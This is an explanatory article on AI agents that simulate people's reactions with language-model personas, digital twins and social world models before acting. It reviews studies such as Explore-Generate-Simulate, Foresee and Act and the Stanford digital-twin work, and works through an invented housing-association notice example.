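# Simulating how people will react before an AI agent acts

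## What it means to simulate reactions before acting

In a reaction check, an AI agent simulates how people will respond to a planned action before deciding whether to take it. In the simplest case, the agent drafts an email to a customer, asks a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) to reply as that customer would, and uses the reply to decide whether to send, rewrite or drop the email. The practice combines two lines of research. Social scientists have tried using language models as stand-ins for survey respondents and experimental subjects, and computer scientists have built agents that predict the consequences of an action before taking it.

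An AI agent pursues an objective by choosing actions and carrying them out, whereas a plain chatbot only produces text for a person to use. People already use agents to make payments, book flights and order groceries, according to Stanford HAI's policy brief *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025). *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) catalogues 30 widely used agent products. Researchers also use "agent" for a simulated person, so simulated people need separate names. A *simulated respondent* is a language model prompted to answer as a described person, and researchers often call a set of them a *silicon sample*. A *generative agent* is a more elaborate simulated person that has a memory, can plan and can act over many steps.

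When an agent's action involves other people, its result depends partly on how they react, whereas a file copies or fails to copy regardless of anyone's opinion. *Anticipating Social Consequences with Distributional World Models* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) starts with the example of an agent making an offer to a customer, who may accept it, counter it or leave, depending partly on the customer's own goals and beliefs. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that predict the results of actions, identifies two things that set social situations apart. First, people's beliefs about a situation change the situation, as when a rumour that a phone line will close makes everyone ring at once and jams it. Second, norms matter, so a prediction in which somebody breaks a promise and nobody minds is probably a bad one. Forecasts about people are also harder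 to check than forecasts about a program, which an engineer can test easily by running the program.

A *social world model* predicts what other people will do and think after a proposed action, and how the situation will change. *Social World Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) splits this task into predicting what the other people will do in the current state and predicting the next state that results from their actions and the agent's.

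### An invented example: repair bookings move online

Suppose that a housing association uses an agent to write to its tenants. From 1 March its 2,000 tenants will have to book repairs on a website, where until now they have telephoned. The phone line will stay open for emergencies and for anyone who cannot get online. The agent has three draft notices, which contain the same facts in a different order:

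- Notice A announces the change and the date in four sentences and mentions the phone line in the last.
- Notice B opens with the reasons: appointments will come sooner, and a text message will confirm each one.
- Notice C opens with the phone number and the promise of help, and comes to the website afterwards.

The association wants most tenants to register on the website within a month. It also wants few angry calls and, above all, it wants no tenant to give up reporting faults. It can send only one notice and cannot take it back. The association and all figures about it below are invented.

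### How a language model comes to answer as someone else

Developers build a language model in two stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict how a document continues, using a vast stock of books, articles, code and conversations. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains why this makes the model able to simulate people. In its example, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. A model can continue this story well only if it represents what each of them wants and knows. In *post-training*, developers feed the model dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust it so that the Assistant's replies become more helpful and accurate and less harmful. According to Marks and his co-authors, the model learns a large cast of characters in pretraining, and post-training refines one of them. They are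 unsure how complete this account is, and Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a summary of the work, includes the worry that longer post-training could make future models less persona-like.

This training history is awkward for a reaction check because the model that has to play an irritated tenant was trained, in its last stage, to be a considerate assistant. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) favours simulation, but concedes that a friendly model may be a worse simulator because it makes people too agreeable, and that a model that avoids expressing prejudice will misrepresent prejudiced people.

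Getting a model to play a part takes only a prompt. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method as giving the model some background characteristics, such as age, gender and education, describing the situation, and asking how this type of person would respond. The background characteristics make up the *persona*, which can be as short as one line giving an age, a sex and an ethnicity. A persona for the housing association might say that the tenant is 71, lives alone, has rented the same flat for 22 years and owns no computer. The prompt would then give the text of Notice A and ask, "What do you do when you have read this?"

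A persona can also be based on one real, identified person, which makes it a *digital twin*. The Stanford researchers interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and put a person's entire transcript in the prompt whenever they asked that person's twin a question. In older social simulations, researchers wrote the rules of behaviour by hand, which made the results easy to interpret but confined each simulation to the situations its rules covered. A language model will produce an answer for almost any situation someone can describe, including ones it has learned nothing useful about.

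### Whom the model has to play

The move to online booking contains at least five different things to simulate.

The agent can simulate one recipient, say a tenant who complained twice last year, to predict how they will take the letter. It can simulate a sample of the population, using a few hundred personas whose mix of ages, incomes and internet access matches that of the 2,000. It can also rehearse its replies to tenants who write back, using a *user simulator*, a model that plays the human side of a conversation with an AI system. The simulated tenant has to remain the same person over ten turns and keep acting annoyed for as long as a real one would.

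The repair contractor, by contrast, is a *counterparty*, meaning a person or organisation with its own goals that responds to the agent's moves. Online booking will change how many jobs he gets and when, and he may use the change to ask for a higher fee. If the agent offers more at the start, he may learn to hold out for more. To simulate him, the model has to represent what he wants, what he would settle for and what he concludes from each offer.

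Finally, the tenants talk to one another. One of them posts a screenshot of a failed booking in the residents' group chat, and by evening people who had no trouble with the website are against it. Simulating an interacting community requires many generative agents that read and answer each other. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) reports that in early work, agents with memory, planning and communication coordinated activities and formed social relationships. *WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that lets policymakers intervene in such a simulation while it runs and compare the resulting branches. These simulations vary greatly in size, and *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) lists one of social media with a million agents.

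*From Individual to Society* (Mou, Ding and colleagues, 2024) sorts the field more coarsely, into simulations of individuals, of small groups with a task, and of societies. It notes that as the number and variety of simulated people grow, the detail in each of them generally shrinks. The same trade-off applies to the tenants, so a convincing simulation of one tenant is weak evidence that a model can forecast the mood of an estate, and vice versa.

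### Four forecasts that are easy to confuse

The question "How will the tenants react?" contains at least four questions, and a simulation can answer one of them well and another badly.

The average response here is the share of tenants who will register within a month if the association sends Notice A. Suppose the true share is 60%, or 1,200 people. *Beyond Averages* (2026) observes that most studies of simulated respondents check whether they match humans on averages like this one and on broad group patterns.

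Responses with the same mean can be spread very differently. If tenants rate their willingness to use the website from 0 to 10 and the mean is 6, nearly everyone may have answered 5, 6 or 7. But the mean is also 6 if 1,200 tenants answered 10 and 800 answered 0, and then the association would have 800 tenants unwilling to use the website. Simulated answers show *underdispersion* when they vary less than those of the real population. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) reports that, in experiments on business operations, this can happen even where a model gets the direction of an effect right.

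Pham and colleagues give a small example of what an agent loses when it considers only one response. A seller can ask $90 or $80. The buyer accepts $90 with probability 0.6 and $80 with probability 0.9, and otherwise leaves. Acceptance is the likeliest response to both prices, so a seller who predicts only the likeliest response asks for $90. Weighting each outcome by its probability reverses the choice:

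- $90 offer: 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 0 = $54 expected revenue
- $80 offer: 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 0 = $72 expected revenue

Strictly, the seller here needs only an accurate average, and Pham and colleagues acknowledge that expected values suffice when the agent cares about a single quantity such as revenue. Spread matters in its own right when harm grows faster than the quantity being predicted. For example, a helpline that can take 60 calls a day can handle 50 calls on each of ten days, but not 500 on the first day and none on the other nine, though the average is the same.

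The agent most needs to forecast the change that an action causes. Researchers call this the *treatment effect*, the difference in response between people who receive an intervention and people who do not. To choose between two notices, the agent needs to know how their effects differ. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) sharply distinguishes the treatment effect from *statistical realism*, which is how closely simulated answers match the averages, spread and group differences of real ones. An example with invented registration rates shows how much the two can differ.

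| | Notice A | Notice C | Gain from choosing C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real tenants | 60% | 64% | +4 points |
| Simulation 1 | 75% | 79% | +4 points |
| Simulation 2 | 62% | 61% | −1 point |

Simulation 1 ranks the two notices correctly, even though its figures are both off by fifteen points. Simulation 2's figures are off by only two and three points, but they put the worse notice ahead. An association that judged the simulations by how closely they matched last year's registration figures could easily make the mistake of keeping Simulation 2.

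The remaining thing to predict is one person's response, which a simulation can get wrong even when its total is right. Suppose 60% of tenants register, and a simulation forecasts the correct total of 1,200 but picks the names at random. Its prediction for any given tenant is right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, compared with 0.6 for guessing that everybody will register. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) raises this possibility about its own group-level results, since a model may reproduce a distribution while diverging substantially from the individuals in it. An accurate total therefore won't help the agent decide which tenants to telephone in advance.

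### What a wrong forecast costs

If the agent trusts Simulation 2 and sends Notice A, 80 fewer tenants register than if it had sent Notice C. Most of the 80 will phone to complain, which takes up staff time, but those who do nothing cost more. A tenant who can't use the website and didn't read to the end of the letter puts up with a dripping pipe until a £150 repair has become a £4,000 ceiling repair. Tenants like her barely affect a forecast of average registration.

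Forecasts can also be too pessimistic. If the simulated tenants are furious about a change that real tenants would not have minded, the association might postpone it or pay for extra telephone staff who sit idle.

Simulating more tenants won't fix either mistake if they all run on the same model. If that model overestimates how carefully people read letters, a simulation of 2,000 tenants will overestimate it too. This is a *correlated error*, meaning one that several models or simulated people share. Adding more of them doesn't average the error out, but it does make the wrong figure look more precise.

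### Three views of what simulated reactions are worth

*Recalibrating the Compass* distinguishes replication, in which a model is asked to reproduce a known effect from human experiments, from simulation of something new, often with no human data for comparison. Most of the evidence about simulated people comes from replication. A reaction check almost always concerns something new, because nobody has sent these notices to these tenants before. Disagreement about reaction checks is largely about how to draw conclusions about new situations from replication results.

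Anthis and colleagues argue that language models can stand in for people well enough for some purposes now, and for more as they improve. They consider simulations ready for pilot and exploratory studies. The opposing view is that simulated reactions are not evidence about people at all, because past agreement between a model and human respondents cannot rule out a systematic error in the next case. Hullman and colleagues raise this objection to researchers who treat model and human answers as interchangeable, though they think simulation can help decide which studies to run. They also describe a third view, that simulations become usable once someone corrects them with human data. Under this view, the association would show the drafts to some real tenants, measure how far the simulated answers differ from theirs, and adjust the other simulated answers accordingly.

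These views differ mostly on questions of fact. Can models predict which message will work, or only what people tend to say? Do simulated crowds vary as much as real ones, and are simulated people too agreeable and too rational? Can a model foresee a contractor adapting or a complaint spreading through an estate? Does training on human responses fix any of these faults? When the model that drafted the notice also simulates the tenants who receive it, it may make the same mistaken assumptions in both tasks.

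## How an agent runs a reaction check

An agent running a reaction check lists the people its action will affect, builds personas for them, shows the personas the planned action, asks how they react and combines the answers. Then it revises the action, goes ahead, asks a human or stops. The choices made at each step can change the result, but mistakes in the list probably affect it most, because every later step considers only the people on it.

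### Listing the affected parties

*Improving Interpersonal Communication by Simulating Audiences with Language Models* (Liu, Yen and colleagues, 2023) presents Explore-Generate-Simulate, a method for choosing what to say. The language model is given a situation and a goal, and draws up the list of stakeholders itself. In one case, an airline spokesperson has 30 seconds to speak to the press after a fatal crash and wants to limit the damage to the company's reputation. The model is prompted to name the stakeholders most relevant to the goal, up to a maximum that the user sets, and to justify each one and weight its relative importance from 1 to 100.

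The prompt also tells the model to include only stakeholders who would influence the goal. This works for a company selling phones, but for the housing association it works only if the goal is complete. If the goal is "get most tenants registered within a month", the model could reasonably leave out a tenant without internet who stops reporting faults, because she hardly affects it. If the goal also says that nobody should give up reporting faults, she belongs near the top of the list.

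Liu and colleagues tested the messages their method produced, but not whether its lists of stakeholders were complete. They suggest letting users add a missing party by hand, such as the board that decides which statements an airline may not make. The housing association could also check its own records for tenants who have never given an email address.

### Building the personas

The agent now has to decide what mix of people to simulate. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports simulated user studies for twelve industry cases and describes five ways to choose the mix. The agent can copy the proportions of the real population, give each group equal numbers, add extra members of a rare but important group, spread the personas widely regardless of proportions, or load the sample with people likely to struggle. If 160 of the 2,000 tenants have no internet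 access, a proportional sample of 200 contains only 16 such tenants. A sample loaded with them would turn up more of their problems, but the agent couldn't use it to estimate how many tenants will register.

Personas also vary in detail. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) tests four levels: no instructions, an instruction to act as a study participant, that instruction plus demographic details, and all of these plus a full life story. Adding detail can reduce a simulation's error without eliminating it. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compares simulated answers with a human survey in which 68% of people chose option A on a question about environmental priorities. Without a persona, 100% of the simulated answers were A. Demographic details lowered this to 95% and full personas to 90%, still 22 points above the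 human result.

Describing the reader with a detail that doesn't fit the audience makes the prediction less accurate. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 to pick which of two Reddit comments had received more upvotes, testing it on 100 pairs from each of five forums. When it played an ordinary reader of the forum, it was right 60% of the time on a cookery forum and 79.4% of the time on a social science forum. The researchers then told it that the reader likes funny comments. Accuracy rose to 70.5% on the cookery forum but fell to 61.9% on the social science forum, whose rules require serious answers.

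Using personas can change which draft wins. Zhu and colleagues describe a case comparing two revisions of a client contract. With personas, the version that changed both the payment and the liability terms had an acceptance rate 17.25 percentage points higher than the version that changed only liability. Without personas, its rate was 15.5 points lower. The prompts also differed in other ways, so the personas may not explain the whole reversal. All the clients were simulated, so the study doesn't show how real clients would have ranked the two versions.

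### Presenting the action

The persona should see what the real person would see and know nothing more. Zhu and colleagues keep the facts, questions and rating scales the same across versions and vary only what they want to test. It's easy to reveal too much by accident. If the background part of the prompt mentions that the phone line will stay open, every simulated tenant knows this before reading the notice, and the test can no longer show the main weakness of Notice A, which is that it doesn't mention the phone line until its last sentence.

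Memory causes a similar problem, because a persona that has read Notice A already knows the news when it gets to Notice B. *Persona Generators* (2026) clears the simulated person's memory after each question for this reason, and *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) sends one persona and one question in each request to the model. The agent can avoid the problem by giving each notice to a fresh copy of the tenant.

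Explore-Generate-Simulate shows the simulated person two drafts side by side, although a real tenant would not compare two notices. Liu and colleagues chose this format because models often give similar messages the same rating, and having to choose between two drafts brings out small differences.

### Three ways to ask for a reaction

The most familiar format is role-play. The agent shows the notice to each persona, asks what that person would do next, and counts the answers.

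The agent can instead ask for the whole distribution at once: "Of these 2,000 tenants, what percentage will register within a month, what percentage will phone, and what percentage will do nothing?" *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that most general-purpose models came closer to the human distribution when they estimated it directly than when the researchers built it up from individual role-played answers. Models that did well in one format also tended to do well in the other. But a list of percentages contains no complaints, so it gives the agent little help with rewriting the notice.

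*Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) combines the two formats by asking each persona for percentages and averaging them. This could matter if, for example, 100 tenants without a computer each have a 30% chance of registering with a relative's help. If every persona names its most likely action, the forecast is that none will register, but averaging the percentages gives the right number, 30 tenants.

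In a direct forecast, the agent asks the model to judge as an analyst, without playing a role from the audience, which notice will bring more registrations and how sure it is. The Reddit test compares role-play with asking the model which comment it would upvote itself, not with a direct forecast. Liu and colleagues describe their baseline as predicting the more popular comment, but the prompt they print doesn't ask for that prediction. Still, role-play shouldn't be the default. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) cites a study in which simulated people predicted reactions to posts less well than a simple classifier that looks only at which words a post contains.

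Whatever the format, the agent should ask what people would do, because people readily approve of things they wouldn't act on. In another case from Zhu and colleagues, about 98% of simulated customers thought a subscription offer was a good deal, but only about 51% would subscribe. The tenants would probably be just as positive if asked "Is this notice clear?", so "What do you do now?" is a better question.

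The reasons behind the answers are useful too, even when the counts are unreliable. In *UnexpectedParrots* (2026), researchers read the simulated reasoning to check whether different groups understood a question the same way. If several simulated tenants conclude from Notice A that the association is closing the phone line altogether, the agent can fix the wording without knowing how many real tenants would make the same mistake.

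The agent should also count missing answers. If the model refuses to write an abusive reply and the agent drops that persona, the results leave out the angriest tenants.

### Combining the reactions

Suppose the agent asks for scores from 0 to 10 on Notices A and B. Tenants without internet score Notice A low because several of them stop reading before the sentence about the phone line. They score Notice B higher because the quicker appointments it promises would help them too.

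| Group | Weight | Notice A | Notice B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants | 60 | 7 | 6 |
| Tenants without internet | 25 | 2 | 5 |
| Repair staff | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| **Weighted score** | | **5.60** | **5.75** |

- Notice A: 0.60 × 7 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.15 × 6 = 5.60
- Notice B: 0.60 × 6 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.15 × 6 = 5.75

Notice B wins narrowly. Now suppose that the agent never listed tenants without internet. The remaining weights add up to 75:

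- Notice A: (60 × 7 + 15 × 6) / 75 = 6.8
- Notice B: (60 × 6 + 15 × 6) / 75 = 6.0

Notice A now leads by 0.8, much more than Notice B's earlier lead of 0.15. The agent would send the worse notice with no reason to doubt its choice.

The result also depends on a weight the model more or less made up. Notice B scores three points higher than Notice A with tenants who have no internet and one point lower with the other tenants. If the other tenants' weight stays at 60, B wins only when the weight for tenants without internet is above 20. Weighting tenants by headcount would also favour Notice A, because 1,840 tenants would each prefer it by one point and only 160 would prefer Notice B by three. Giving 8% of the tenants a weight of 25 assumes that they have more to lose, and the association should make that judgement itself.

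Forced choices would also have picked Notice A, even with the complete list. A gets 60 points from tenants, B gets 25 from tenants without internet, and the repair staff split their 15 equally, so A wins by 67.5 to 32.5. A forced choice records which notice a group prefers, but not how much worse off the other notice would leave it. Explore-Generate-Simulate runs each choice three times and averages the results, which shows how consistent a preference is without measuring how much is at stake.

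An agent that wants to protect the worst-off group can choose the notice with the highest minimum score. Here that is B, whose minimum is 5, compared with 2 for the other notice. When Liu and colleagues tried this rule on their crash statements, it selected the message that human raters had ranked 17th out of 30, while the weighted sum selected the one they had ranked first. The rule doesn't make up for a group missing from the list either. Without the second group, both notices have a minimum of 6, so the rule can't distinguish between them.

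### How Explore-Generate-Simulate did with human raters

Liu and colleagues combine these steps in a program that also writes the messages. In the Explore stage, GPT-4 produces three ordinary pieces of advice and one unorthodox one. In the Generate stage, it writes three messages for each piece of advice and each pair of pieces, for a total of 30 candidates. In the Simulate stage, it lists the stakeholders and writes a role and a question for each one, with the question tied to the goal. For a phone launch, the question for media outlets is which presentation would make them more likely to cover the product.

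Each simulated stakeholder then compares every candidate with every other. A candidate gets one point for a win and half a point for a tie, and the program adds up the points across stakeholders using their weights. With 435 pairs and three repetitions, each stakeholder makes 1,305 comparisons. In 2023 this took two to four hours and cost about $15. Whether it is worth doing depends on how much harm a bad message could do.

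To test the program, the researchers wrote eight scenarios, including the crash statement, a dating profile and a marital argument, and collected 12,180 ratings from 652 people in the UK. With each scenario weighted equally, the messages the program chose averaged 6.42 out of 10, compared with 5.60 for messages GPT-4 wrote directly and 5.88 for messages it wrote after reasoning step by step. The paper claims that the method beat direct writing in every scenario, but according to its own figures, the method scored lower in two, the dating profile and a barista's greeting to a customer.

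These averages don't show how much the simulation contributed, since a program that writes 30 messages has more good ones to choose from. A better test compares the chosen message with the average of the 30. Simulation raised the score from 6.03 to 7.95 for the crash statement and from 6.18 to 7.80 for the marital argument. For the dating profile, it lowered the score from 5.41 to 5.05, so picking a profile at random would have been better on average.

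The individual choices show the same split. The simulated stakeholders agreed with the human ratings on 78% of pairs in a scenario about sharing a secret with a colleague, but on only 41% of pairs of dating profiles, which is below the 50% expected by chance. On pairs whose human ratings differed by at least a point, which should be easier to judge, agreement rose to 91% for the secrets but fell to 31% for the profiles. GPT-4 seems to have misjudged what makes a good dating profile, and running the simulation more times would not have fixed that.

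The human ratings are also limited because the crowdworkers who gave them only imagined the situations, such as tipping the barista. Many questions asked them to imagine being someone else, such as a stubborn husband deciding whether to admit he was wrong. Only three of the eight scenarios had more than one stakeholder, so the study provides little evidence about how well GPT-4 sets the weights.

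### Simulating the next move in a conversation

Unlike a notice, a negotiation with the repair contractor involves several exchanges. The social world model of Zhou and colleagues handles this by keeping a written record of the situation and updating it as the conversation continues. For each step, the record holds the state of the surroundings and what each person observes and does. It lists each person's beliefs, goals and feelings under their observations and labels them as invisible to everyone else. The contractor's entry might record that he has read about the online bookings and privately worries about losing his regular jobs.

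The model makes its two predictions from this record:

- P(others' actions | current state)
- P(next state | current state, others' actions, agent's action)

The next state includes how the contractor interprets the agent's move. Zhou and colleagues get both predictions by prompting ordinary language models, with no special training.

The accuracy of a reaction check depends heavily on whether the record is right about who knows what. Zhou and colleagues tested this with ParaToMi, a set of stories in which someone moves an object and the model must identify where another character thinks it is. OpenAI's o1 model answered 83.5% of the questions correctly from the story alone, and 94.3% when it also had a record generated by the smaller o3-mini. In a sample of 64 wrong answers that o1 gave using its own records, mistakes in the record caused about 80%.

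Foresee and Act uses the record to check one move before the agent makes it:

1. The agent drafts an action, say an offer to pay the contractor 5% more per job.
2. A language model predicts the next state. The contractor takes the early offer as a sign that the association is desperate, and decides to ask for 10%.
3. The agent reads the prediction and rewrites its action, perhaps making the increase depend on quicker appointments.

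Zhou and colleagues tested the method on SOTOPIA-hard, a set of difficult scenarios from a benchmark in which two characters with private goals talk to each other. An evaluator rates how far the agent achieves its goal on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers tried different combinations of models as agent and predictor. Most combinations scored higher with predictions, by up to 18%, but some stayed level or did worse. Better agents were not necessarily better predictors. GPT-4.1 scored 6.04 as an agent and Llama 4 scored 4.52, but their scores as predictors were almost the same, at 6.34 and 6.36.

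With o1 as the agent and o3 as the predictor, predictions helped in both cooperative and competitive scenarios, but more in competitive ones. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the agent may be using information about the other side's goals. That would make sense, since competitors have reasons to hide goals that cooperative partners will often share.

GPT-4o played the other side in every conversation, and no person took part. The 18% therefore measures success against one model. Three of the four models tested also come from OpenAI, and they may predict GPT-4o's behaviour more easily than a contractor's. Zhou and colleagues identify the judge only as "an evaluator".

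A higher score also doesn't prove that the predictions were right. Jiang and Wang (2026) point out in *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap* that a negotiating assistant can get a good deal while misjudging how the other person will respond. They argue that a direct test needs an action chosen by the system or the experimenter, a real person's response to it, and a forecast to compare with that response. They checked every experiment in 25 papers on language models, and none had all three.

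Foresee and Act also predicts only one move ahead. Chu and colleagues distinguish this one-step prediction from simulating a whole sequence of moves, which an agent needs to do to compare plans. Zhou and colleagues stopped at one step partly because errors build up over longer simulations, and a plan can look better in simulation than it turns out to be in practice. If the contractor accepts the 5% and asks for more six months later, a one-step check won't have predicted the later request.

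### Revising, proceeding, asking or stopping

Neither method gives the agent the option to do nothing or ask someone. Explore-Generate-Simulate returns the best of its candidates even if all of them are bad, and Foresee and Act prompts the model only for a version that achieves the agent's goal better. Whoever builds the agent has to add those options, and it is best to set the rules for them before seeing any scores. The association might decide that no notice goes out if any group scores it below 3, which would block Notice A, and that a member of staff chooses if the top two are within half a point of each other.

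The agent could then move the phone number to the top of Notice B and run the check again. A few rounds are reasonable, but each one also fits the notice more closely to the quirks of the simulated tenants. Liu and colleagues saw something similar in a scenario about haggling over a vase. GPT-4 suggested that the buyer offer to promote the artisan's work on social media in exchange for a discount, and the simulated artisan liked the idea, so the offer ended up in the winning message. Human raters gave messages with this offer an average of 5.56, compared with 6.20 for messages without it. Testing the final draft on new personas, run on a different model, gives the agent some chance of catching such a mistake.

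Liu and colleagues also describe a version in which a person can review or change any step, which takes more work. A reviewer with only a few minutes should check the list of affected parties, the weights and the most negative replies. A housing officer who knows the tenants would probably notice at once that people without internet are missing from the list, which checking the scores would not reveal.

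If the agent goes ahead, it should write down its forecast first. Jiang and Wang propose recording the predicted probability of each response before anyone chooses the action, then scoring it by the squared difference from what happened, so lower scores are better. An agent that gave a tenant a 70% chance of registering scores 0.09 if she registers and 0.49 if she doesn't. By April the association would have 2,000 such scores to review before trusting the next check.

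## The case that language models can stand in for people

People write a lot about how they react to things. Tenants complain about their landlords on forums, customers review plumbers, and voters explain their votes. Pretraining on this text should teach a model how a pensioner and a student would each respond to a rent rise, and a persona specifies which one to simulate. Jacy Anthis, a leading advocate of simulation, calls the models "remarkably similar to people" in Miller (2025), *Social Science Moves In Silico*.

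### Where the idea came from

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) tested this argument in *Out of One, Many* using GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. They argued that language models "do not contain just one bias, but many", whereas most researchers at the time treated a model's bias as a single fault to be reduced. They also argued that describing a particular kind of person brings out the matching bias, and called the closeness of that match *algorithmic fidelity*.

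They also had an answer to the objection that internet users are not a fair sample of the public. The researcher takes the mix of personas from a real population and uses the model only to predict how each kind of person responds. Suppose a model gives tenants under 65 an 80% chance of registering for online repairs and older tenants a 40% chance. Four-fifths of the people who write online are under 65, but only half of the tenants are:

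- Mix of online writers: 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 40% = 72%
- Mix of tenants: 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60%

The correction works only if the 80% and the 40% are right. Older people without computers write little online, so the 40% may be mostly guesswork, and reweighting gives that figure more influence.

For their main test, Argyle and colleagues built personas from people who had answered the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters, and had GPT-3 complete a sentence about how each had voted. The simulated vote matched the reported one for 85% of people in 2012, 87% in 2016 and 89% in 2020, even though GPT-3's training text ended in 2019. But the personas included each person's party and political ideology, which make most votes easy to guess. In 2020, the match was 97% for strong partisans and 53% for independents, barely better than chance. The association could run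 into the same problem. If a persona includes the fact that a tenant has no computer, that tenant's reaction is mostly easy to guess, but the tenants whose decision depends on the wording of the notice are probably the hardest to predict.

Argyle and colleagues claimed to simulate only the spread of answers in a group, not particular individuals. They were confident within that limit, and suggested using simulated samples before collecting human data or where none exists.

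In 2023 the economist John Horton named the simulated person *homo silicus*. Economists often work out what *homo economicus*, an imaginary and perfectly rational person, would do with given prices and preferences. Horton proposed giving the same prices and preferences to a language model and observing what it does. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2026), the current version of his paper, gives two reasons to expect realistic behaviour: the training text contains many discussions of what to buy and how to bargain, and it includes most published social science.

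Horton and colleagues based one experiment on a 1986 survey question about a hardware shop that raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a snowstorm. About 82% of people called this unfair. The researchers had GPT-4 answer as people with views from socialist to libertarian, and varied the new price from $16 to $100. Left-leaning personas always called the rise to $20 unfair, right-leaning ones objected less, and larger rises generally seemed less fair. Because GPT-4's training data probably included descriptions of the original study, the researchers also translated the question into ten languages and rewrote it with other goods, such as bread before a holiday. The pattern held, which makes it unlikely that GPT-4 was repeating one memorised answer. However, the 1986 survey didn't vary the price or the politics, so it can't confirm the new results.

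Horton and colleagues describe such experiments as "more akin to the practice of economic theory" than to data collection, and expect researchers to confirm the results with people. All three have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, whose website documents their simulation software.

### A thousand people and their digital twins

The best-known evidence for this view is a Stanford study of digital twins, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 1,052 American adults, chosen to resemble the national population in age, gender, race, region, education and politics. An AI interviewer talked to each of them for two hours, following a script and adding its own follow-up questions. Sociologists had written the script for another project, and its topics ranged from childhood to views on policing. The transcripts averaged about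 6,500 words.

The model is given the whole transcript in its prompt and answers as that person. For multi-step tasks, the researchers add short notes on what the twin has already seen and answered. According to Stanford HAI, lead researcher Joon Sung Park compares the result to a good friend or a therapist predicting someone's answers.

For comparison, the researchers built two simpler versions of every participant. One knew only the person's age, gender, race and political ideology, and the other had a paragraph the person had written about themselves. Participants and simulations then took the same tests:

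- 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a standard American survey of attitudes and behaviour
- a 44-item personality questionnaire
- five economic games played for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger
- five published experiments, each comparing people who saw different versions of a situation

Two weeks later, the participants took all the tests again, which showed how consistent their answers were. The survey and personality scores below are relative to that consistency. The experiment scores are plain correlations between simulated and human effect sizes.

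| Test | Interview | Demographics only | Own paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Personality | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Experiments | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

Interviews also made the twins' accuracy more even across political groups. On the survey, the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-predicted groups shrank from 12.35 percentage points with demographics to 7.85 with interviews.

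The twins predicted participants' choices in the games less well, with a correlation of 0.66, and their average error was not significantly smaller than that of the simpler versions. The two-hour interviews helped predict what people say about themselves, but did not measurably help predict what they do with money. This is a serious weakness for a reaction check, which has to predict actions.

### What the 85% means

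Suppose a tenant answers 100 questions and repeats 80 of her answers two weeks later, while her simulated twin matches 68 of the original answers. The twin's *normalised accuracy* is 0.68 / 0.80 = 0.85. Dividing by her own consistency is reasonable, because a twin shouldn't be expected to predict answers that she changes within two weeks. But the twin still gets only 68% of the answers right, not 85%. In the study, the twins matched 68.85% of people's original answers and people repeated 81.25% of their own, so the twins were wrong almost a third of the time.

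It also matters how well someone could predict people's answers without a twin. Park and colleagues have since revised the study, replacing GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5, and the revision includes a simple baseline that predicts the most common answer to each question for everyone.

| Method in the 2026 revision | Survey answers matched |
|---|---|
| Commonest answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographics only | 60.4% |
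| Person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Always guessing the most common answer gives a normalised accuracy of about 0.75, so 0.85 is less impressive than it sounds. The gap between guessing the most common answer and people's own consistency is about 20 points. Interviews close half of that gap, which is a real achievement, but demographics close only one point. Argyle and colleagues could still be right, since groups can differ in their spread of answers while sharing the most common one. But the result suggests that a persona made of age, sex and ethnicity contains very little information about the individual.

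One point in the twins' favor is that finding the most common answer requires a survey, which the agent doesn't have before it takes a new action.

The revision also changes the advice on how to build twins. In 2024, Park and colleagues concluded that interviews work better than surveys, but in the revision the two work equally well. The two versions of the paper withheld different amounts of survey information from the model, which may explain part of the change. A housing association could get people to fill in a questionnaire much more easily than sit through a two-hour interview, though the one used in the study was very long.

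The interviews might have contained the answers to some survey items, so the researchers checked all 54,694 pairings of survey items and interview questions for near-identical wording and removed the 27 survey items they flagged.

The study doesn't seem to have been published in a journal. A Stanford project page lists it as a working paper under a newer title, *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*, and the 2026 revision names no journal. Three of the authors, including Park, founded Simile, a company that simulates human behaviour, and a fourth owns shares in it. They designed the study and collected the data before founding the company, but revised the paper afterwards.

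### Why accurate twins may still misjudge a new action

*Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI copies of individual people, calls the study the strongest evidence of its kind, but notes that it covers only responses to questionnaires and tasks. The study doesn't test whether a copy behaves like the person in a live conversation or changes as the person does over the years.

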